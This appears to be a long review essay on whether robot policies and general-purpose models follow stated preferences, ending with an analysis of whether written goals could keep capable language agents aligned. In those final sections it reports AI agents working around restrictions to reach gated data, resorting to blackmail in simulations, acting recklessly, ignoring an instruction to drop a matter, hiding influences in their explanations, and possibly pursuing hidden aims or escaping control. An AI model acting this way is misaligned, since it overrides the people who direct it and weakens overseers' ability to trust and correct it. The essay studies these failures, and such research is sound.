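### Is the single sentence really the problem?

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their new sentences differed from the old ones in two ways. The new sentences were matched to shorter stretches of movement, and they described how the movement was done, which the old ones rarely did. The experiment doesn't show which difference made the policies respond.

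Other evidence suggests that the second matters more. RoboFollow has one sentence per demonstration, but the sentences differ whenever the manner differs, and π0 learned 16 combinations of slab, route and orientation almost perfectly.

Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*. They trained a VLA on simulated tasks that a robot can do in two ways, such as gripping an object low or high, or passing an obstacle closely or widely. Each demonstration had one label describing how the task was done, such as "grasp low". On new combinations of objects, before any further training, the policy followed the requested grip height 88% of the time and the requested placement (centre or corner) 80% of the time.

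The researchers then trained the same policy further on 100 demonstrations of each new task, split evenly between the two manners, with the ordinary task sentence and no label. Obedience fell to chance, at 50% for grip height and 52% for placement. But success at the grip-height task rose from 85% to 95%, so anyone watching only the success rate would have thought the policy had improved. Obedience probably fell because the same sentence now went with both manners, which taught the network that the words don't determine the grip. Ordinary fine-tuning may have the same effect on any policy that can follow such requests.

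Labelling the new demonstrations prevents this loss. Hong and colleagues had already trained their network to recognise how a task was done, as well as to do it in a requested way, by having it answer questions such as whether the robot had gripped the object low or high. The network labelled the new demonstrations with 96.4% accuracy, and the researchers then trained the policy on those labels. Across five kinds of preference, the policy did as requested in 83.8% of trials, compared with 59.4% for a policy trained on the new tasks without labels. On a real arm, it followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, which involved pushing a bowl past an obstacle at a requested distance or playing a billiard shot directly or off the cushion. When the researchers shuffled the labels in simulation, the share of trials in which the policy followed the request fell back to about 50%, so the gain came from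 labels that matched the demonstrations rather than from the extra words alone.

These are fixed phrases with two values each, and the demonstrations have to include both. A user can ask for "low" or "high" but not "just below the handle". *FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried much richer language. A vision-language model wrote detailed descriptions of 47,159 robot recordings, and people then corrected them. The descriptions average 97 words, compared with nine for the original instructions, and include details such as which arm moves, where it makes contact and which way it turns.

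Tests on a real two-armed robot kept each scene almost the same and changed one detail of the request. A policy trained on equal amounts of detailed and ordinary instructions violated 12% of the requests, compared with 34% for one trained on ordinary instructions alone. On requests to approach from above or from the side, mixed training raised the score from 60 to 78 out of 100. A policy trained only on detailed instructions did worse than the one trained on the mixture, perhaps because people don't usually give robots 97-word instructions.

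Policies still struggled with new combinations. When Hu and colleagues asked for the left hand to put an object in the right-hand bowl, a pairing absent from training, the best policy scored 10 out of 100. This resembles the L2 failures in RoboFollow, where policies had been trained on every movement and every word but not on that arrangement of words. Such failures matter for preferences because people combine preferences freely, and no one can record a demonstration for every combination of grip, route and speed.

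The policies tested by Guo and colleagues and by Park and colleagues had learned from a narrow set of scenes or from task sentences alone. Neither group tested π0.7, which was trained on far more varied data and on labels describing how a task was done. Testing π0.7 on instructions about the near and far halves of a towel would show whether broader training is enough to make a policy follow such instructions.

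## General-purpose models that control robots directly

The policies tested on RoboFollow and SIMPLER-IN had to learn from robot data how to move the arm in response to a phrase like "the near half". A general-purpose language model has already learned a lot about such phrases from text. If it can control the arm directly, through code or numerical commands, it might follow an instruction about how to do a task that no robot demonstration covered.

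### Code as Policies: "a bit" becomes a number

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write a short Python program for each request. The prompt lists functions that the program may call, such as one that looks up an object's position and one that picks an object up and puts it somewhere else. A few worked examples follow, then the new request. For "move the banana a little to the left", a program in this style would be:

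```
target = get_pos('banana') + [-0.1, 0]
put_first_on_second('banana', target)
```

The numbers are in metres, so the banana moves 10 cm. An example in the researchers' prompt moved a bowl 30 cm "toward the left". For a new request containing "a bit to the right", the model reduced the distance to 10 cm without being told what "a bit" meant. A fixed skill list like SayCan's would need a separate skill for this.

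Code can also express a fallback, such as "a pear if there is one, otherwise an apple", in a single if-else statement. If the robot has a function for setting its velocity, the program can also change its speed. In one published example, the program doubled the speed in response to the word "faster".

But a program can control only what its functions accept. The function that moves the banana takes only an object and a destination, not a grip, so "by the stem" is lost here too. The model also wrote its programs without seeing the scene, relying on an object detector for names and positions. Ten centimetres may be right for a block in the middle of a table but wrong for a glass near the edge. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, calls this gap between symbolic code and the continuous physical world the central bottleneck.

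### Gemini Robotics-ER: pointing without moving

Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models interpret the scene, but another network controls most of the robot's movement. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, meaning reasoning about physical space, objects and actions. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the ER model handles high-level reasoning and a vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the robot. *ABot-ER* (2026) presents a similar model and describes such models as returning a judgement about the scene, an ordered plan or a position in the image, but no motor commands. Chen and colleagues' steerable policies could take such a position as a command.

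Google introduced the ERQA benchmark along with these models. It consists of multiple-choice questions about images, so a good score is evidence that a model understands a physical scene, but not that it can act in one. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the ER line has since developed from a reasoning model into one that directs VLAs.

### GPT-6 Astra and the painting

In July 2026, general-purpose models still did very badly at controlling a robot arm directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models camera images and force readings from a simulated arm in a kitchen and let them send movement commands. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks.

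OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports "astonishingly good" results after five attempts. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (Huxiu [虎嗅网], 2026) reports that the arm was an SO-101, which costs about $150, and that Astra used a camera to monitor the painting as it worked.

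The painting was a demonstration, with no score and no second subject to compare it with. It also provides little evidence about following preferences, because the reference image already showed what the result should look like. The Huxiu article reports that in other tests, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford, goes back to using a list of ready-made skills. Astra calls these skills on a humanoid robot and keeps a memory of where things are. 凤凰网's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Ifeng, describes videos in which the robot tidies a kitchen and fetches medicine from a drawer that was out of view. The footage is heavily sped up.

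### 2,100 scored trials

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 trials per task. At each turn, Astra received images from cameras on the robot's head and each wrist, the position of both arms, and the number of steps left. It also had the instruction and a description of the task and its scoring. It did not receive depth measurements or the positions of objects.

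Astra could give only two commands. One set a target position, angle and gripper opening for either arm, and ordinary planning software calculated the joint movements. The other let Astra give up. Each trial allowed up to 100 turns, so Astra could retry a failed grasp, but each trial counted only once.

Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials. The best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard reached 19.3%, but those policies had not received the task descriptions, so the comparison isn't quite equal. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, with the same commands and information as Astra, succeeded in 0.9% of trials.

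Results varied widely between tasks. Astra succeeded 30% of the time at sorting objects by a description in words, compared with 0.7% for the best trained policy. It never succeeded at inserting tubes in a rack, which the best trained policy did 59.3% of the time. In a task based on mahjong, Astra completed none of its 50 trials, although one recording shows it choosing the right tile. One trained policy completed 90%.

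Part of this weakness came from the software around the model. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to that software step by step on a smaller set of 111 RoboDojo trials. Letting Astra keep every image from the trial, and stopping each movement after about 0.8 seconds so that it could look again, raised its score from 29.7 to 38.0 out of 100. Adding depth estimates, gripper readings, code for calculating positions and unlimited turns raised it to 50.3. Replacing target positions with named operations did not help.

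Allowing more retries helped even more. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a group signing as the Joint Research Team let Astra study each benchmark's training demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9%. A simulated robot can drop things without consequence, but on real robots the same group saw motors overheat and collisions trigger emergency stops that ended the trial.

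### Understanding the request

To follow a wish, a robot has to interpret the words, find a plan that respects them and carry it out. General-purpose models have largely solved interpretation for instructions about which object to use. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these models on the simulated benchmark RoboColiseum. The table gives their scores out of 100, with partial credit, and those of Paimon, the trained policy with the highest overall score.

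| Model | Instruction following | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (trained policy) | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |

The instruction-following tasks specify objects by colour, size, shape or number, or give two options joined by "or". None is devoted to exclusions, and the only one that involves more than choosing an object is to straighten something, which is an end state. Rewording the instructions lowered Astra's score by 13 points.

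The Joint Research Team's results show more directly that Astra does not share the earlier policies' failure to follow changed requests. With notes from earlier practice and the larger step limit, Astra scored above 95% on the LIBERO benchmarks in the study. These included LIBERO-PRO, where π0.5 and other trained policies had nearly always failed when the request changed. Unlike those policies, Astra has no learned routine from robot training to fall back on.

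### Planning for it

The results for planning are mixed. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran Astra on 164 tasks from five benchmarks. It succeeded in 73% of trials on tasks that depend on understanding the instruction and in 33% on tasks with many steps. It usually chose sensible steps but overlooked their physical consequences. When told to open a drawer and put a bowl in it, Astra opened the drawer first, which blocked the arm from reaching the bowl.

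That kind of oversight matters when a user asks a robot to be careful. A model may interpret "mind the glass" correctly and still choose a movement that hits the glass with the robot's elbow. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra knock over a tower it was building while reaching for the next block.

### Moving accordingly

Movement is the weakest part. Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-GeoMotion, whose tasks combine simple instructions with strict geometric constraints, such as moving and turning an object at the same time. Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time. These constraints are part of the task rather than preferences, but a user's preference about the angle of a cup or the route of a knife would require similar control.

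Some evidence suggests that Astra's movements respond to written advice. When Zhou and colleagues gave it step-by-step descriptions of five difficult tasks, its success rose from 64% to 78%. That is seven more successes in 50 trials, which could be chance, and some of the gain came from identifying the right object. Zhou and colleagues did not test reversed advice, so their result isn't strictly comparable with that of Park and colleagues, who had found that correct advice helped trained policies no more than reversed advice did. When Zhou and colleagues added a recorded trajectory and video frames, success rose to 86%, but Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration made Astra slightly worse overall on RoboDojo.

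The commands a model has also limit what it can express. On RoboDojo, Astra can set the angle of the gripper, so it could take a banana by the stem. It could go around an obstacle by choosing targets on the far side, but the planning software picks the path between targets, and the command has no setting for speed. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), each target comes with a duration, so the model could express "take your time" as a longer duration.

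### Why keep a trained policy underneath

Astra is slow. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 7.8 minutes per trial on LIBERO-Plus and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo, roughly nine to ten times as long as some trained policies. It is far slower on tasks that need constant adjustment. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra generated a humanoid's walking movements, and a 30-second run took 250 calls of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The simulation was paused during each call, but a real robot can't pause halfway through a step.

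Using general-purpose models to control robots directly is also expensive. The best version that Wang and colleagues built costs at least $12.53 per trial. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) puts the cost at about $5 per trial on a real two-armed robot. In the harder of two tests on that robot, Astra picked the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

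Precision is the third reason. The Joint Research Team's real robots succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. On EBench, a simulated benchmark of household, shop and factory tasks, Astra succeeded in 11.3% of high-precision trials, and Yao and colleagues found that giving it a trained policy to call did not solve the problem.

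Across all of EBench, though, Astra's success rate rose from 46.7% to 56.0% when it could hand over to a trained policy, and the token cost per success fell by more than half. In the Galbot Team's tests on ten RoboDojo tasks, adding π0.5 raised the success rate from 26% to 48%.

This arrangement may make preferences harder to follow. On EBench, the trained policy receives the original task instruction regardless of what Astra chooses to do next. If Astra infers that the user wants the cup held by its handle, the policy doesn't receive that information. The Galbot Team's results hint at the same problem. On the task of sorting objects by a description in words, adding π0.5 lowered the score from 60 to 38, although with only five trials each.

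In the Galbot Team's version, π0.5 proposes each series of movements, and Astra can accept, change or replace it. Astra could in principle reject a grasp that ignores the user's wish, but π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movement, and Astra intervened mostly to keep the task on track.

Roboticists disagree about whether the trained policy will still be needed. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could both reason and move well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted this because Astra reacts slowly to sudden changes. Astra is also too big to run on the robot itself, so the robot would probably still need a small local model in case its connection failed.

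### The test that is missing

None of these evaluations scored whether a general-purpose model followed a stated preference. The Joint Research Team's prototype of a future benchmark comes closest, because its requests are worded the way people would naturally say them and it scores how useful the outcome is. One failure it revealed was leaving a refrigerator open, which violates a preference most people would never think to state. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports on a safety benchmark for models that control a robot arm, but that benchmark tests whether models carry out dangerous requests, not whether they respect a user's preferences about ordinary ones.

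The missing experiment is a counterfactual test of how Astra follows preferences, with and without a trained policy underneath, in scenes like SIMPLER-IN's two-coloured carrot. It would score obedience separately from success. Comparing the preference with the model's written plan and the arm's recorded path would show whether a failure arose in understanding, planning or movement.

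## The argument that stated preferences could keep capable agents aligned

If a person can tell a robot not to wake the baby, perhaps people could also tell a far more powerful system not to harm anyone. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this would solve much of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set out the argument in detail in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). They are concerned with the chance that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals.

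### Goals stored as sentences

In this argument, a language agent is a program built around a language model and files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. The program repeatedly prompts the model to summarise what has happened and write the next plan. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town. An agent named Sam Moore started the day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening other residents were discussing his chances. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, also fits this definition, and SayCan nearly does.

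Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that this design avoids three problems with agents trained by reward. The first is that designers often reward the wrong thing. In 2017, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. With a language agent, the designer writes "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense rules out flipping.

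An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One agent was trained to open chests with keys in mazes that had many chests and few keys. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, it kept collecting keys. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to choose the gem, though its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. A designer could tell an agent that follows plain-language instructions which one matters.

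Finally, people can read a language agent's goals and plans and correct a sentence they don't like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the language model itself remains hard to interpret. They compare it to a human brain, since people can explain their decisions even though nobody can trace those decisions through the neurons.

### From 10% to 0.05%

To estimate the effect on the risk, they start with four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Each probability is conditional on the rows above it being true. The last two columns show the estimates if language agents lower the first three probabilities by a lot or by a little.

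| Proposition | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Small reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that isn't | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They go on to disempower humanity permanently | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

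The 0.05% estimate holds only if the argument is right. All the reductions depend on the same few premises, so if one premise fails, several reductions may disappear together. Someone who is 90% sure of the argument, and would accept Carlsmith's figures if it were wrong, should put the risk at 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong, so the objections matter more than the exact size of the reductions.

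### Telling SayCan to "be aligned"

A contributor to an online forum asked why engineers couldn't scale SayCan up to AGI and tell it to "be aligned". The language model would then favour plans that fit that description. In a similar proposal, the decision-making software would query the model about ethics. If someone shouted "stop", its output would be that people want a machine to stop when they say so.

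The contributor also thought SayCan was safe from hidden goals because it hadn't used reinforcement learning. SayCan did use it in part, to produce its affordances for picking things up. Others replied that a network might develop goals under other kinds of training.

A more immediate difficulty is that SayCan's scoring could make a robot ignore an instruction to stop. Suppose the user says "stop", and the language model gives "done" a score of 0.6 and "pick up the can" a score of 0.1. The affordance of "done" is fixed at 0.1, and suppose that of picking up the can is 0.9. Multiplying each score by its affordance gives 0.06 for "done" and 0.09 for "pick up the can", so the robot picks up the can. A designer could add a rule that "stop" overrides everything, but then the safety would come from the rule rather than from the model's knowledge of ethics.

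A later proposal, natural language alignment, is to give an early AGI a collection of alignment research and an instruction to "be aligned in the sense we're trying to get at". Critics usually object that one sentence holds far too little information to define human values. Supporters reply that the sentence only has to point to something the model has already learned. If the model had a million distinct ideas of what people might want, picking one would take about 20 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 1,000,000), which a short sentence can easily carry.

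This reply works only if the right idea is among the million and the sentence identifies it. One critic expects a model to learn what people think they want, which may differ from what they would want if they were wiser. The proposal's supporters also treat it as unfinished, and suggest having models draft and improve their own written principles. This would build on methods that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, already uses in training.

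### Predicting text and pursuing what it says

A language model first learns to predict text, and the most likely continuation of "here is a perfectly aligned plan" may not be an aligned plan. In response to this concern, the contributor who asked about SayCan prompted GPT-3 for a plan to make as many pencils as possible in line with human values. It proposed sustainable materials, efficient manufacturing and ethical distribution. This shows that the wording of a request influences the plan, but this plan is too vague to give much idea of what an agent following it would do.

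People also say that lying is wrong and then lie, so a faithful imitation of human text would include both the principle and the lies. Models' moral judgements could be unstable as well. Delphi, a model built to answer moral questions, rated a 90% chance of saving 500 lives better than saving 400 for certain, but reversed its answer when the options were swapped. An agent that used Delphi to choose between two rescues could have chosen either one, depending on the order in which its software listed them.

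The objection has lost some of its force since companies began training language models further on human ratings and on completed tasks, because the models' output is no longer just the likeliest text. But this training uses rewards, which brings back the problems that language agents were supposed to avoid. The designer of a language agent may not have to write a reward function, but someone has usually written one for the model inside it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves give examples of these problems. Models trained on human ratings tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, explained how to steal without getting caught.

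### Wishes that people state incompletely

Suppose someone asks a robot to get their grandmother out of a burning house, and one of two otherwise equally good plans would destroy her music collection. The request doesn't mention music. Older arguments about AI risk used cases like this to show how hard it is to specify everything people care about. A modern language model can infer that the collection matters, because it has learned from its training text that people value such things.

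Common sense helps less when people differ, as TidyBot's owners do about where socks belong, so the agent has to ask. A well-aligned agent would decide whether to ask about apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to the user, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. APRICOT did part of this calculation for groceries in a fridge, and even there it often settled on a wrong rule. Human values in general are much harder, though APRICOT dates from 2024 and current models would probably do better.

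People can't state their wishes in advance for situations nobody has thought of. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that mines the seabed, out of contact with people, and finds an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They admit that the agent might carry on mining, but point out that a human might too. The comparison is fair for a single agent but less reassuring for AGI, since many copies of the same system could make the same mistake.

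### Understanding a wish without acting on it

A system could answer every question about ethics correctly and still make decisions on some other basis. Supporters of the argument reply that developers have strong reasons to make a system's decisions depend on those answers. Experiments can partly show how well developers can do this, but different experiments test different parts of the connection between answers and decisions.

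In the robot studies, the link from words to movement is often weak. π0.5 went for the old object when the sentence named a new one, and the policies tested on SIMPLER-IN gripped the carrot by the requested end about as often as chance would predict. These policies were given the goal in plain English and still followed habits from training, much like the agent that kept collecting keys. So stating a goal in the input doesn't by itself prevent misgeneralisation. But we can infer little from these results about the motives of a frontier model. A small policy that grips the wrong end of a carrot does so because it never learned which movements the words call for, not because it considered the request and rejected it.

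Agents that work on computers are better evidence about motives, because a frontier model can usually understand a restriction and obey it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by Claude, including working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Because these cases are all failures, they don't show how often Claude respects a restriction, but they do count against the idea that an agent will obey a restriction as long as it understands it.

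Correcting an agent in words can fail too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports on a simulation in which Claude found that a new AI model had apparently failed a safety test. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told Claude to drop the matter, but it kept raising the alarm and coached an employee on whistleblowing. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on what the speaker meant by "aligned", which the instruction "be aligned" doesn't specify. Someone who wants a machine that stops on command would call it a failure, but someone who wants a machine with good values might approve.

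Another difficulty is that a language model that judges a separate planner's plans may be accurate enough for a weak planner but not for a strong one. Suppose the model wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. A planner that considers ten plans will almost never find a harmful one that passes. A planner that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass, and if those reach the goal faster, it will tend to choose one of them.

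### A language model with aims of its own

Alignment researchers often divide the problem into outer and inner alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger describes outer alignment as matching the training objective to human goals, and inner alignment as matching the goal the model pursues to the training objective. A written goal mostly addresses outer alignment. A language model that has developed aims of its own could still write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those aims.

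Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who give this example, think it is unlikely. They argue that the language model doesn't know its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

The second point still partly holds, but the first applies to the agents of 2023. Today's agents generally receive descriptions of their tools and job. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents from 2026, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that reasons, even badly, about whether its surroundings are real has some information about its own situation.

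The same assessment found recklessness, which Anthropic describes as a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. An agent with no secret aim would behave the same way if it put too much weight on its task and too little on the user's unstated wishes about how to do it. Rewriting the goal might then help only a little, because the problem would lie in how the agent weighs those wishes.

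It is also unclear how much of a model's reasoning appears in the text. One reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum version pointed out that people have never put many of their beliefs and desires into words, and asked how much a written list could capture. A 2023 experiment found that GPT-3.5 and an early Claude sometimes explained their answers without mentioning a hint in the prompt that had influenced them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini couldn't reproduce this with GPT-4. They also propose having a second model check each plan, or acting only when ten copies of the model agree. But the copies would probably miss most of the same problems, so their agreement would add less safety than agreement among ten independent models.

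Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see more danger in descendants of Gato, a 2022 DeepMind network that produced actions directly, if such systems handled physical objects without writing down their plans. Robot policies such as RT-2 and π0 have largely developed in that direction. Hi Robot and π0.7 add a layer of written commands back on top, but a command like "pick up one piece of lettuce" gives little information about how the arm will do it.

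Further training can reduce particular failures. Anthropic reports substantial progress on earlier simulations in which models had resorted to blackmail, but its researchers found new kinds of harmful behaviour when they searched a wider range of simulated jobs. Because they were looking for failures, the results don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The results do suggest that good behaviour on a known test may not carry over to a new one.

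### An agent that obeys anyone

Even if stated preferences can keep agents aligned, people could end up less safe. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that if a sentence is enough to align an agent, criminals can align agents to their own goals, so progress on alignment may do more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that misuse is a serious risk but objects to how Yum compares the outcomes. Kirk-Giannini argues that surveillance systems and cancer detectors will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment, so they shouldn't count for or against it. Yum's list of bad outcomes also leaves out the loss of control that alignment is supposed to prevent. Kirk-Giannini concludes that Yum would have to show that alignment increases the expected harm from misuse, such as bioweapons, by more than it reduces the expected harm from AI systems escaping human control,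 but doesn't estimate either amount.
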